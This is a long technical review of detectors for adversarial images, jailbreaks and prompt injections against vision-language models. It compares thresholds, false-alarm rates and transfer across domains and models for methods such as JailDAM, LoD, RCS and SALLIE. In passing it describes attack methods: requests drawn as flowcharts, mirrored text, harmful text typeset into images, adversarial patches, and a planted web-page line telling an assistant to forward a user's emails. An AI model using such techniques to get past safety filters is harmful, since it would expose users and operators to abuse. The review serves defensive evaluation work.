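Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measured transfer between attacks by AUROC in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. Their detector compares an image with 70 general prompts about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food, summarises the pattern of similarities in 43 numbers, and passes these to a small neural network. When they trained it on PGD and tested it on four other attacks, AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.998.

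A detector at the lower end of that range could miss many attacks. For one CLIP model on CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the CW attack had an AUROC of 0.996 on CW, while one trained on PGD had an AUROC of 0.904 on the same attack. If the scores for clean and attacked images were normally distributed with equal spread, detection at a 5% false-alarm rate would fall from 98% to 58%. The assumption seems reasonable here because, in a PGD test that reports both AUROC and detection rate, it predicts a detection rate of 93% from the AUROC, which matches the measured rate.

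Vashagh and Razavi-Far chose a threshold on validation data but reported only AUROC for the new attacks. Attackers who know which detector they face can usually reduce detection more than switching attack methods does.

In their original experiments with PIP, Zhang and colleagues also tested a change of attack. They trained the classifier on attacks against the language model's output. On 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images altered by the same attack, it caught 96.5% of the altered images, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the altered images came from an attack on the image encoder, it caught all of them, but the false-alarm rate was 10%.

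Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to the difference between the attacks. That can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed classifier gives a clean image the same score whichever altered images are in the test. Either the classifier or the clean images must have differed between the two tests.

### Why combining layers helps

The SAEgis paper uses an ensemble because different attacks may leave traces at different depths, and a detector that uses only one layer would then miss attacks that barely affect that layer. The paper tested this idea on medical images, using SSA-CWA to choose the features and M-Attack to alter the test images.

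| Layers | Altered images caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First vision layer | 83% | 2% |
| Middle vision layer | 56% | 0% |
| Projection layer | 30% | 1% |
| First and middle vision layers | 79% | 1% |
| First vision and projection layers | 90% | 3% |
| Middle vision and projection layers | 88% | 2% |
| All three | 90% | 2% |

The projection layer performed worst on its own but helped most when combined with another layer. Adding it to the middle layer raised detection from 56% to 88%, whereas combining the two vision layers did slightly worse than using the first alone. The vision layers probably make similar mistakes, so averaging them helps little.

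Averaging scores across layers helps when the layers misclassify different images. A clean image that activates many features at one layer will usually activate an ordinary number at another, so its average falls below the threshold, while an altered image tends to score somewhat high at both. If the middle and projection layers had independent, normally distributed scores with equal spread, detection rates of 56% and 30% at a 2% false-alarm rate would combine to about 72%. The measured rate was 88%, but the comparison is rough with 100 images and slightly different false-alarm rates.

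The same reasoning explains why the ensemble didn't reduce false alarms across domains. Averaging cancels variation specific to one layer. If photographs activate more of the selected features than medical images do at all three layers, the average also rises, and only a new threshold can correct for that.

### Recalibrating on the new domain

Wan and Yang measured the effect of resetting the threshold for a new image domain. They applied detectors fitted on ImageNet to photographs of food, photographs of textures, and satellite images from EuroSAT. For each detector, they compared a threshold set on 50,000 ImageNet images with one set on 3,000 clean images from the new domain, both with a target of 0.5%. The table shows the results for satellite images altered by PGD-40.

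| Detector | False alarms, ImageNet threshold | Detected | False alarms, satellite threshold | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLID | 57% | 84% | 0.2% | 29% |
| Defend-CLIP | 0% | 9% | 0.45% | 52% |
| CSR | 0.05% | 89% | 0.2% | 97% |
| TTP | 0.05% | 99% | 0.05% | 99% |
| VoteAlign | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

GeoLID, which scores an image by how its features lie among those of its neighbours, flagged more than a hundred times as many clean satellite images as intended. Recalibration brought the false-alarm rate below target but reduced detection from 84% to 29%. The original detection rate was high largely because GeoLID flagged most images, whether clean or adversarial.

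Defend-CLIP, which measures how far an image's features drift as noise is added, had the reverse problem. Its ImageNet threshold was so high for satellite images that it flagged no clean ones but caught only 9% of attacks. The new threshold caught 52% and added almost no false alarms. On food photographs, detection rose from 35% to 89%.

VoteAlign and TTP hardly needed recalibration. VoteAlign caught every successful attack in all three domains under both thresholds, and its highest false-alarm rate was 0.25%, on textures. Each domain had only about 100 to 200 of these attacks, though, so a true miss rate of 1% or 2% could have gone unnoticed. VoteAlign had also been trained on PGD-40, the attack used in this test, so the test, like those of SAEgis, didn't combine a new domain with a new attack.

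The number of calibration images matters more at such low targets. Wan and Yang found that, with a 0.1% target on ImageNet, using 10,000 calibration images instead of 3,000 narrowed the range of detection rates across random subsets by 92%.

### Calibrating on harmless noise

An operator who can't collect images from every future setting can make the calibration images harder. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) does this for models that control robots from camera images and instructions. An attacker can make such a robot fail by placing a printed patch in the camera's view.

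The detector uses the robot's joint sensors and the camera's known position to work out where the arm should appear in the image. It then finds the parts of the image whose features in the model resemble those of a robot arm. The score is the distance between the expected location and the one found from the features. It rises when a patch has features like an arm's or hides those of the real arm.

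To set the threshold τ without using any attacks, the researchers pasted patches of random noise into clean training images and chose τ so that the detector flagged fewer than 5% of the patched images. On clean images without patches, the false-alarm rate averaged 1.7% for one robot model, OpenVLA, and 0.9% for another, π0, and was at most 3% in each of four groups of tasks. The detector caught 98% of attacks on OpenVLA and 94% on π0.

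The noise patches are benign, but they disturb the model more than ordinary images do, so they raise τ and leave a margin for ordinary variation. The higher threshold reduced detection only slightly because most attacks scored far above it.

The margin only covers disturbances that affect the score in a similar way. Random patches resemble a sticker or a stray object, but not a knocked camera. When Wang and colleagues rotated the camera view by 5 degrees without updating its recorded position, the score separated the rotated images from normal ones with an AUROC of about 0.95 for both models. They present this as an added benefit because a displaced camera also needs attention, but these are false alarms for a detector meant to find attacks. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the attack threshold would flag more than half of the rotated images.

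The detector was also tested, without refitting, on images with new lighting and backgrounds. Its AUROC stayed above 0.90 for every attack, but no false-alarm rate was reported for these images.

### A threshold that barely changes

DiffCAP, from Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, has a threshold that transfers well, although it isn't a detector. It cleans every image before the model sees it:

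1. It adds a little random noise to the image.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between the CLIP features of the image before and after this step.
3. It repeats both steps until the similarity reaches a threshold τ.
4. It removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy images into clean ones.

The idea is that noise drowns out the attacker's changes, and that stable features are a sign that it has. Fu and colleagues added noise to pairs of clean and altered images until the similarities of the two groups had the same distribution, then set τ to the average similarity of the clean group.

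This gave a threshold of 0.95 for ImageNet photographs and 0.97 for both black-and-white sketches and handwritten digits. Across five CLIP image encoders, the threshold ranged from 0.956 to 0.967. MCM's thresholds, by contrast, can differ by a factor of 80 between label lists.

The range is narrow partly because cosine similarities between nearly identical images are all close to 1. Going from 0.95 to 0.97 reduces the distance from 1 by 40%, from 0.05 to 0.03. Swapping the thresholds gives better evidence of how well they transfer. On attacked ImageNet images, CLIP's accuracy was 69.2% with their own threshold of 0.95 and 66.7% with the sketch threshold. On attacked sketches, it was 53.1% with the sketch threshold and 51.9% with the ImageNet threshold. Without a defence, accuracy was close to zero on both.

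DiffCAP compares an image with a slightly noisier copy of itself, so differences in subject and style between domains largely cancel out. SAEgis compares an image with a fixed calibration set, so these differences remain. A misplaced threshold also does less damage in DiffCAP, because it leads to slightly too much or too little noise rather than a wrong decision about the whole image.

However, this method also cleans every benign image, which can degrade fine detail. On questions about text in unaltered images, cleaning lowered the LLaVA model's accuracy from 37% to 28%.

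## Jailbreak detectors that mistake unfamiliar requests for malicious ones

Many jailbreak detectors work like out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. They learn what ordinary requests look like and flag whatever looks different, so they need no examples of jailbreaks. But harmless requests can be unusual too. If a detector has learned only from everyday photographs, a question about a chest X-ray may score as high as an attack.

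Other detectors also learn from known attacks, and flag a request when it is more like those attacks than like benign inputs. They are less likely to mistake unfamiliar requests for malicious ones, but their scores, and sometimes their thresholds, depend on which attacks the developers collected.

### JailDAM

Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, introduced a detector of the same name that needs neither jailbreak examples nor access to the protected model's internal states:

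1. GPT-4o turns written content policies into about 40 short concepts for each harmful category, such as "data breaches" for privacy. CLIP converts each concept into a list of numbers.
2. CLIP does the same for the text and image of a request. JailDAM compares both with the concepts and passes the similarities through a softmax.
3. An autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, processes the result. Nian and colleagues trained it on safe inputs only.
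4. The score is the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between what goes into the autoencoder and what comes out. JailDAM flags the request if the error exceeds τ.

The autoencoder should reconstruct safe requests well and others badly. During use, JailDAM also replaces rarely used concepts with features of new inputs, which raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.11 on three collections of attacks. But each replacement can change the scores of later requests while the threshold τ stays the same.

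JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.955 on 528 jailbreaks and 218 benign inputs. The benign inputs all came from MM-Vet, a set of questions about images. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of test is easy. A simple detector that measures how far LLaVA's hidden state for an input is from its hidden states for benign examples reached 0.994.

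### Adding benign inputs from elsewhere

Hua and colleagues trained JailDAM on 80% of MM-Vet and tested it on the remaining 20% and on attacks from MM-SafetyBench. Without retraining the detector, they then made the test harder by adding unfamiliar benign data: questions about medical images from VQA-RAD and text-only instructions from Alpaca.

| | Familiar benign data | Unfamiliar benign data added |
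|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Attacks caught | 97.6% | 94.5% |
| Share of flagged inputs that were benign | 5.1% | 43.1% |

The last row is one minus precision, not the false-alarm rate. Adding benign inputs would lower precision even if JailDAM flagged the same share of them as before. The average scores are better evidence that the new data caused the problem. They were 0.099 for familiar benign inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for medical questions.

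The scores of medical questions and attacks overlapped almost completely, so no new threshold would separate them.

The share of attacks caught also fell slightly, so the attacks, their scores or τ must have changed. Perhaps the researchers chose a new τ for the second test, or JailDAM's changing concepts altered the scores.

The text-only instructions still scored low, so not every unfamiliar input causes false alarms. JailDAM may have trouble with medical images partly because its softmax always divides a total weight of 1 among harmful concepts. Even an X-ray that resembles none of these concepts gets a pattern of weights across them, and the autoencoder may not have been trained to reconstruct that pattern.

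### Learning to Detect

Learning to Detect (LoD), which Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced, also uses a reconstruction error. But it first discards most information that has nothing to do with safety:

1. At each layer of the protected model, a linear classifier reads the hidden state at the last token of the request and estimates the probability that the request is harmful. The researchers trained these classifiers on 100 safe requests and 100 openly harmful ones, without any jailbreaks.
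2. LoD keeps the layers whose classifiers are at least 90% accurate on validation data. Their probabilities form a short list, S.
3. An autoencoder trained on 320 safe inputs rebuilds the list as Ŝ. The score is δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖², the sum of the squared differences.

Jailbreaks get lower estimated probabilities than openly harmful requests, but on average higher ones than safe requests. An unfamiliar but harmless question should get low probabilities at every layer, so the autoencoder should reconstruct it well.

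Liang and colleagues tested this with university-level questions about art, computer science and mathematics. On LLaVA, the average scores were 0.03, 0.10 and 0.11, compared with 0.10 for ordinary benign inputs and 0.48 to 0.90 for attacks, depending on the type. They don't report how many questions exceeded τ. If the mathematics scores were normally distributed, about 3% would exceed it on LLaVA and 5% on CogVLM. So LoD seems to handle new subjects better than JailDAM, although this test included no medical images.

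The researchers set τ at the 90th percentile of scores on about 100 safe inputs from MM-Vet v2, a larger version of MM-Vet, which gives a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The thresholds were 0.253 for LLaVA, 0.335 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.207 for CogVLM. With so few calibration inputs, sampling error alone gives the actual false-alarm rate a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

They tested LoD on 400 other inputs from MM-Vet v2 and on six attacks it had not been trained on. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score at τ, then the detection rate at a stricter threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate. When attacks and benign inputs are equally common, flagging every input gives an F1 score of 0.67.

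| Attack | How it works | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack | Draws the request as a flowchart | 0.960; 47.7% | 0.955; 99.9% | 0.931; 70.5% |
| JOOD | Transforms inputs into unfamiliar forms | 0.908; 44.3% | 0.939; 81.5% | 0.886; 76.7% |
| HADES | Combines constructed images with perturbations | 0.963; 98.0% | 0.957; 98.3% | 0.941; 99.8% |
| MML | Hides the request in mirrored text and scrambled words | 0.955; 0% | 0.951; 0% | 0.906; 0% |
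| VAJM | Perturbs the image | 0.957; 79.7% | 0.951; 99.5% | 0.928; 93.8% |
| UMK | Perturbs the image and adds an adversarial text prefix | 0.953; 22.3% | 0.931; 79.0% | 0.933; 89.5% |
| Average | | 0.949; 48.7% | 0.947; 76.4% | 0.921; 71.7% |

The MML results show how much LoD's detection rate depends on the target false-alarm rate. With equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, LoD's F1 score of 0.960 on FC-Attack is possible only if its false-alarm rate on LLaVA was at most about 8%. Its F1 score of 0.955 on MML then implies that it caught at least 91% of MML attacks at the same threshold. At 1% false alarms, it caught none. Nearly all the MML attacks must therefore have scored higher than most benign inputs but lower than the top 1%.

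Liang and colleagues describe one of those high-scoring benign inputs, a request for Python code that reproduces a figure, which scored higher than an MML attack. So LoD, like JailDAM, sometimes mistakes unfamiliar requests for malicious ones, and this affects strict thresholds most.

### HiddenDetect and GradSafe

Some detectors look for particular signs of harm in the model's internal workings. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that the model is about to refuse. It converts the hidden state at several layers into scores for possible next words, then measures how closely these match a list of words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The paper leaves the threshold for users to set and reports an average AUROC of 0.92 on LLaVA.

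GradSafe pairs a request with the reply "Sure" and computes gradients, which show how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. It flags the request if these gradients resemble those of a few known harmful prompts.

Liang and colleagues set both detectors' thresholds with the same 90th-percentile rule as LoD's. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Attack | HiddenDetect: LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM | GradSafe: LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
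|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack | 0.741 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 0.234 | 0.892 | 0.000 |
| JOOD | 0.802 | 0.876 | 0.373 | 0.355 | 0.813 | 0.114 |
| HADES | 0.943 | 0.896 | 0.748 | 0.430 | 0.847 | 0.065 |
| MML | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| VAJM | 0.926 | 0.734 | 0.633 | 0.074 | 0.921 | 0.558 |
| UMK | 0.497 | 0.517 | 0.606 | 0.000 | 0.876 | 0.202 |

An F1 score of zero means the detector caught essentially no attacks. For a given model and detector, the benign inputs and τ were the same in every row, so differences between rows come from the attacks.

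AUROC was often a poor predictor of low F1 scores. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.86 for FC-Attack on CogVLM, but its F1 score was 0.009, which corresponds to about two attacks caught out of 400. GradSafe's F1 score of zero for UMK on LLaVA was easier to predict because its AUROC was 0.03, meaning almost every attack scored lower than almost every benign input.

HiddenDetect's design may explain its failures. Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreaks weaken the signs of refusal and delay them until later layers. An attack that suppresses refusal therefore tends to lower HiddenDetect's score too.

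Hua and colleagues tested GradSafe with its original fixed threshold of 0.25 and found the opposite problem. On LLaVA, it caught 97% of attacks but flagged 65% of benign inputs. The test data also differed, but the contrast shows that a detector's results mean little unless we know how its threshold was set.

### Comparing benign and malicious distances

Hua and colleagues' method, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), measures how close an input is to known benign inputs and to known malicious ones. They choose a layer of the protected model using 100 pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmless and one harmful. A small network then compresses the last token's hidden state at that layer into a vector of 256 numbers, z. They train this network to place inputs from the same dataset close together and benign and malicious inputs far apart.

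One version of RCS uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far z is from a dataset's average μ while allowing for the dataset's spread, given by its covariance matrix Σ:

D(z; μ, Σ) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The score is the distance to the nearest benign dataset minus the distance to the nearest malicious one:

s(x) = min D(z; benign) − min D(z; malicious)

The other version compares individual examples. It scales every z to length 1 and finds the k-th nearest benign example b₍ₖ₎ and the k-th nearest malicious example m₍ₖ₎, with k = 50:

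s(x) = ‖z − b₍ₖ₎‖ − ‖z − m₍ₖ₎‖

In both versions, a higher score means the input is relatively closer to the malicious examples.

To illustrate the Mahalanobis version, suppose z is a single number. Benign inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and malicious inputs have mean 6 and standard deviation 2. The distance is then the number of standard deviations from the mean.

| z | Distance to benign | Distance to malicious | RCS score | Log-likelihood ratio |
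|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6.8 |
| −5 | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −3.3 |
| −8 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6.8 |

A detector that used only the distance to benign inputs would score −5 as more suspicious than 4. RCS ranks 4 as more suspicious, because −5 is unusual but no closer to the attacks.

The last column is the logarithm of how likely the value is among malicious inputs divided by how likely it is among benign ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector with the same false-alarm rate catches more attacks than one that puts a threshold on this ratio. For normal distributions, it is

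½(D²benign − D²malicious) + ½ log(|Σbenign| / |Σmalicious|)

RCS leaves out the squares and the last term, so it only approximates the ratio. In the table, 4 and −8 have the same ratio but different RCS scores, even though Hua and colleagues describe the two measures as monotonically related.

The input at −8 also shows that comparing distances doesn't always separate unfamiliar inputs from malicious ones. This input lies on the opposite side of the benign inputs from the attacks, but both RCS and the likelihood ratio point to an attack because the malicious group is more spread out. The lemma's guarantee covers only attacks distributed like those the detector learned from.

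### Tests on new attacks and new benign data

Hua and colleagues trained RCS on 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious inputs. The benign ones came from MM-Vet and two sets of text instructions. The malicious ones included openly harmful prompts, role-play jailbreaks and two of the three attack types in JailbreakV-28K, a collection of attacks on vision-language models.

The test set contained the remaining attack type, FigStep, which writes the harmful request inside an image. It also contained adversarial images and harmful text prompts from other datasets. All the benign test data came from datasets not used in training. The benign data included harmless questions with alarming wording (such as how to "kill" a computer process) and VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their photographs.

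The RCS figures below are averages over 20 training runs, for the layer with the highest accuracy.

| Detector | Model | Benign inputs flagged | Attacks caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCS, nearest neighbours | LLaVA | 10.1% | 94.1% | 0.977 |
| RCS, Mahalanobis | LLaVA | 15.2% | 97.2% | 0.986 |
| RCS, nearest neighbours | Qwen2.5-VL | 17.8% | 96.1% | 0.963 |
| RCS, Mahalanobis | Qwen2.5-VL | 24.2% | 98.2% | 0.981 |
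| RCS, nearest neighbours | InternVL3 | 15.5% | 97.5% | 0.926 |
| RCS, Mahalanobis | InternVL3 | 17.0% | 95.2% | 0.962 |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA | 16.8% | 79.9% | 0.901 |
| JailDAM | CLIP | 27.1% | 70.6% | 0.789 |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder | CLIP | 24.4% | 93.4% | 0.915 |

The last row shows the effect of adding malicious examples to JailDAM while changing little else. Hua and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on malicious inputs and subtracted its reconstruction error from the benign autoencoder's. Detection rose by 23 percentage points, but false alarms fell by less than 3 points. In this test, the malicious examples mostly helped JailDAM recognise attacks and did little to stop it flagging unfamiliar benign inputs.

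RCS separates benign inputs from attacks well, but its thresholds were too low for the new data. On LLaVA, the Mahalanobis version had an AUROC of 0.986. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold midway between their means would flag 6% of benign inputs and miss 6% of attacks. The actual threshold flagged 15% and missed 3%.

The false-alarm rate also varied between training runs. Its standard deviation was 5.2 percentage points, and it was as low as 2.8% in one run, while the same detector's AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.001. Hua and colleagues attribute the variation to the compression network, which has about a million parameters but was trained on only 2,000 examples.

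### A threshold that depends on the attacks

RCS's rule for choosing τ makes the false-alarm rate harder to control. Hua and colleagues choose the τ that maximises a weighted combination of balanced accuracy and F1 on held-out training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign inputs let through. The chosen τ therefore depends on attack scores as well as benign ones, whereas LoD's percentile rule uses only benign scores.

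Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for benign inputs, 2 for hard attacks and 4 for easy attacks. The table shows the threshold τ that maximises balanced accuracy for two mixes of these attacks in the calibration data.

| Calibration attacks | τ | Benign inputs flagged | Hard attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 1.68 | 5% | 63% |
| 20% easy, 80% hard | 1.11 | 13% | 81% |

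The false-alarm rate nearly triples, although the benign inputs and the score are the same in both rows. An operator who adds hard new attacks to the calibration data could therefore unintentionally cause many more false alarms. A 95th-percentile rule would give τ = 1.645 in both cases.

The threshold τ that maximizes F1 also depends on how common attacks are. If attack scores have mean 3 and half the inputs are attacks, the best τ is about 1.45, which catches 94% of attacks. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the best τ is about 3.35, which catches only 36%. Half of RCS's training data were malicious, so its rule suits an attack rate that few services will see.

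Operators can use a different rule, since a percentile threshold can be set for any score. Hua and colleagues suggest calibrating τ to a strict limit for real use, such as 1% false alarms. The mix of attacks would then still affect the score but would no longer directly affect τ.

### Which data an operator can get

Contrastive detectors can miss attacks that differ from those in their training data. Hua and colleagues tested RCS on conversations in which the harmful intent emerges over several turns. With no such examples in training, it classified only 11.2% of them correctly. Adding five to ten examples greatly improved detection, while performance on the original data held up. However, someone has to notice a new type of attack before examples of it can be added.

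Training a detector on varied attacks helps it catch new ones. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, trained a detector on the activity of neurons that seem to help jailbreaks succeed. They trained one version on the varied attacks in JailbreakV-28K and another on FigStep alone, then tested both on JAMLLM, an image-altering attack that was new to both. On LLaVA, with at most 5% false alarms, the version trained on JailbreakV-28K caught 94% of the JAMLLM attacks and the version trained on FigStep caught 52%.

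A detector built without attack data won't necessarily recognise new attacks either. In the same tests, JailDAM caught 93% of FigStep attacks but only 34% of JAMLLM attacks. Nian and colleagues designed it for harmful requests hidden in the visible content of an image, and JAMLLM's small pixel changes may barely affect the CLIP features it uses.

LoD is a compromise, since it learns from openly harmful requests but not from jailbreaks. Liang and colleagues also tried training its autoencoder to reconstruct harmful requests badly. This raised AUROC for MML and lowered it for JOOD on all three models. On CogVLM, AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.99 for MML and fell from 0.97 to 0.90 for JOOD. They kept the autoencoder trained only on safe inputs because its results were more consistent.

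Benign examples are usually easier to collect than new attacks because ordinary users supply them. This favours setting the threshold τ from benign scores, even when the scoring method uses attack examples, provided the calibration set includes unusual but benign requests such as questions about medical images.

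## Moving a detector to another model or from text to images

Many jailbreak detectors use the hidden states of the model they protect, so replacing that model changes every score. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) tested on both text and images how much of such a detector an operator has to refit for a new model.

Their detector, also called SALLIE, looks for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads for a user. For example, a web page might contain a line telling an AI assistant to forward the user's emails to a stranger. An attacker can also put the line in an image, where a text-only filter will miss it.

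### How SALLIE scores an input

SALLIE compares each input with a store of about 44,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples, all of which have been through the same model:

1. It runs the input through the model once, without generating an answer, and takes the hidden state at the last token from each of several layers.
2. At each layer, it finds the k stored examples with the most similar hidden states, measured by cosine similarity. Some versions first compress the hidden states with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which they vary most.
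3. It computes the share of those k neighbours that are malicious.
4. It averages the shares over the layers and flags the input if the average is at least τ.

For a set of layers L, the score is

s(x) = (1/|L|) Σₗ (malicious examples among the k nearest at layer l) / k

With k = 11 and eight layers, the score is based on 88 neighbours. If 22 of them are malicious, it is 0.25.

The share of stored examples that are malicious affects the scores. Text and images occupy different regions of the hidden-state space, so an image's neighbours are probably mostly other images. About 36% of the stored image examples are malicious, compared with 28% of the text examples. If neighbours were drawn at random from stored examples of the same type, an image would score about 0.36 and a text input about 0.28. Adding more attacks to the store would tend to raise the scores of benign inputs too, even with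 the same model.

### Three ways to set up a new model

Every new model needs its own stored hidden states, because one model's hidden states can't be compared with another's. SALLIE also has four settings: k, the amount of PCA compression, the range of layers and τ. Azov and colleagues chose these separately for text and images, using three methods.

In the shared regime, all models use the same k, compression, layer range and threshold τ. In the threshold-only regime, each model gets its own τ but shares the other three settings. In the fully calibrated regime, each model gets its own value for all four. In every regime, the researchers chose the settings that missed the fewest attacks while keeping false alarms on a validation set to at most 0.1%.

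They chose the shared settings using two small vision-language models, Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5. They left out a third, SmolVLM2, because no shared settings met the 0.1% limit on all three. They also held out Gemma-4 to test the settings on a new model. The table gives F1 scores on separate test data.

| Model | Input | Shared | Threshold only | Fully calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
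| Gemma-3 | Images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4 | Text | 0.62 | 0.79 | – |
| Gemma-4 | Images | 0.68 | 0.98 | – |
| Phi-3.5 | Text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5 | Images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2 | Text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2 | Images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The largest gain came from lowering Phi-3.5's image threshold from 0.90 to 0.68. At 0.68, the detector caught 630 of 646 attacks and flagged none of 460 benign inputs. It can't have had false alarms at 0.90 either, so its F1 score of 0.50 there means it caught only about a third of the attacks. The scores already separated attacks from benign images, but most attacks scored below 0.90. Lowering Gemma-4's image threshold from 0.90 to 0.61 similarly raised detection from roughly half to 96%, with three false alarms.

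A shared threshold τ has to meet the limit on both models used to choose it, so the model that needs the higher threshold determines it. On images that was Gemma-3, which needed 0.899, so it gained nothing from refitting. On text it was Phi-3.5, which needed 0.688, close to the shared threshold of 0.70. Refitting the text threshold therefore made no difference for Phi-3.5 but helped Gemma-3, whose threshold could drop to 0.608.

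For SmolVLM2 on text, no threshold met the 0.1% limit on false alarms. The shared settings give each text 36 neighbours, three at each of 12 layers. Even a threshold that flags a text only if all 36 are malicious flagged more than 0.1% of the benign validation texts. Azov and colleagues used that threshold, 0.973, because it gave the fewest false alarms. It caught 19% of attacks and flagged 2% of benign texts.

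The fall in F1 from 0.68 to 0.32 may overstate the harm. The text test set has 913 attacks and 600 benign inputs, so flagging every input would give an F1 of 0.75. An F1 of 0.68 could mean that the shared threshold caught 52% of attacks with 2% false alarms, or that it caught 85% of attacks and flagged every benign text.

### Image thresholds from 0.06 to 0.96

When the researchers refitted all four settings, the image thresholds were 0.95 for Gemma-3, 0.06 for Phi-3.5 and 0.96 for SmolVLM2. The Phi-3.5 detector flags an image with five or six malicious neighbours out of 88, while the SmolVLM2 detector requires 52 out of 54. With Phi-3.5's threshold, the SmolVLM2 detector would need only four malicious neighbours out of 54 to flag an image.

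The three models use different layers and numbers of neighbours, which accounts for some of this range. Even with the shared settings, the image thresholds ran from 0.61 for Gemma-4 to 0.92 for SmolVLM2.

The next table shows how the fully calibrated thresholds did on the test data. Each had a false alarm rate of at most 0.1% on the validation data.

| Model | Input | τ | Attacks missed, validation | Attacks missed, test | False alarms, test |
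|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Text | 0.61 | 4% | 23% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-3 | Images | 0.95 | 23% | 29% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5 | Text | 0.65 | 3% | 34% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | Images | 0.06 | 15% | 0% | 10.7% |
| SmolVLM2 | Text | 0.85 | 26% | 60% | 0.2% |
| SmolVLM2 | Images | 0.96 | 29% | 72% | 0% |

On Phi-3.5 images, false alarms rose and misses disappeared, as happens when benign and attack scores rise together. A higher threshold would probably have reduced false alarms while adding few misses. On Gemma-3 text, false alarms and misses both increased, so no threshold could have matched the validation results.

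The validation data help explain the gap. Of the 14,292 benign texts, 14,042 came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The 1,000 benign images all came from one collection of questions gathered from the web. A 0.1% limit allows 14 false alarms on those texts and one on those images. The researchers also used the same data to choose among 175 combinations of the other three settings, which favours combinations that happened to do well on those inputs.

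The validation texts included jailbreaks but no prompt injections, which made up two thirds of the text attacks in the test. So the 3% and 4% miss rates on validation text are weak evidence of how often injections would be missed.

The two results without false alarms also cannot confirm that the false-alarm rate stayed within the 0.1% limit. With no false alarms on 460 benign images, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to 0.8%. A test would need about 3,000 benign images without a false alarm to make a rate above 0.1% unlikely.

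### Where the errors come from

Azov and colleagues also broke down the errors of the fully calibrated detectors by dataset. The table gives the share of attacks missed and the share of benign inputs flagged.

| Source | Kind | Phi-3.5 | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Injections written in images | 0% | 100% |
| VPI-Bench | Injections in images | 0% | 1% |
| FigStep | Jailbreaks written in images | 0% | 24% |
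| StrongREJECT | Text jailbreaks | 39% | 20% |
| BoolQ | Text injections | 20% | 17% |
| Dolly | Text injections | 44% | 13% |
| HotelReview | Text injections | 32% | 45% |
| LLaVA-Bench | Benign images | 37% | 0% |
| HallusionBench | Benign images | 9% | 0% |
| MM-Vet | Benign images | 5% | 0% |
| BoolQ | Benign text | 0% | 7% |
| Dolly | Benign text | 1% | 11% |
| HotelReview | Benign text | 0% | 0% |

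The Gemma-3 detector missed 29% of image attacks. It missed all 140 Astra injections, which made up about three quarters of its misses. The researchers made these images by typesetting text prompts on a plain canvas, in a layout that appears nowhere in the training data. Gemma-3's hidden states do contain some sign of the attack, because averaging them over all tokens, instead of using only the last one, let the detector catch 76% of the Astra images while flagging 1.7% of benign images. The Phi-3.5 detector caught every Astra image using the last token.

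On Phi-3.5, LLaVA-Bench supplied only 60 of the 460 benign images but nearly half of the false alarms. An operator whose users sent similar images could see a false-alarm rate of 37%, compared with the average of 10.7%. On Gemma-3, all the false alarms on text came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and Dolly, a set of general instructions. The sources that caused false alarms differed between models, so an operator can't assume that a list of difficult inputs from one model applies to the next.

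### Other detectors under the same limit

Azov and colleagues set thresholds for several earlier detectors by the same rule, allowing at most 0.1% false alarms on the same validation data. The RCS figures are averages over three training runs of its nearest-neighbour version.

| Detector | Model | False alarms, text | False alarms, images | Text attacks missed | Image attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
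| RCS | Phi-3.5 | 32% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| RCS | Gemma-3 | 4% | 34% | 31% | 10% |
| RCS | SmolVLM2 | 7% | 1% | 91% | 83% |
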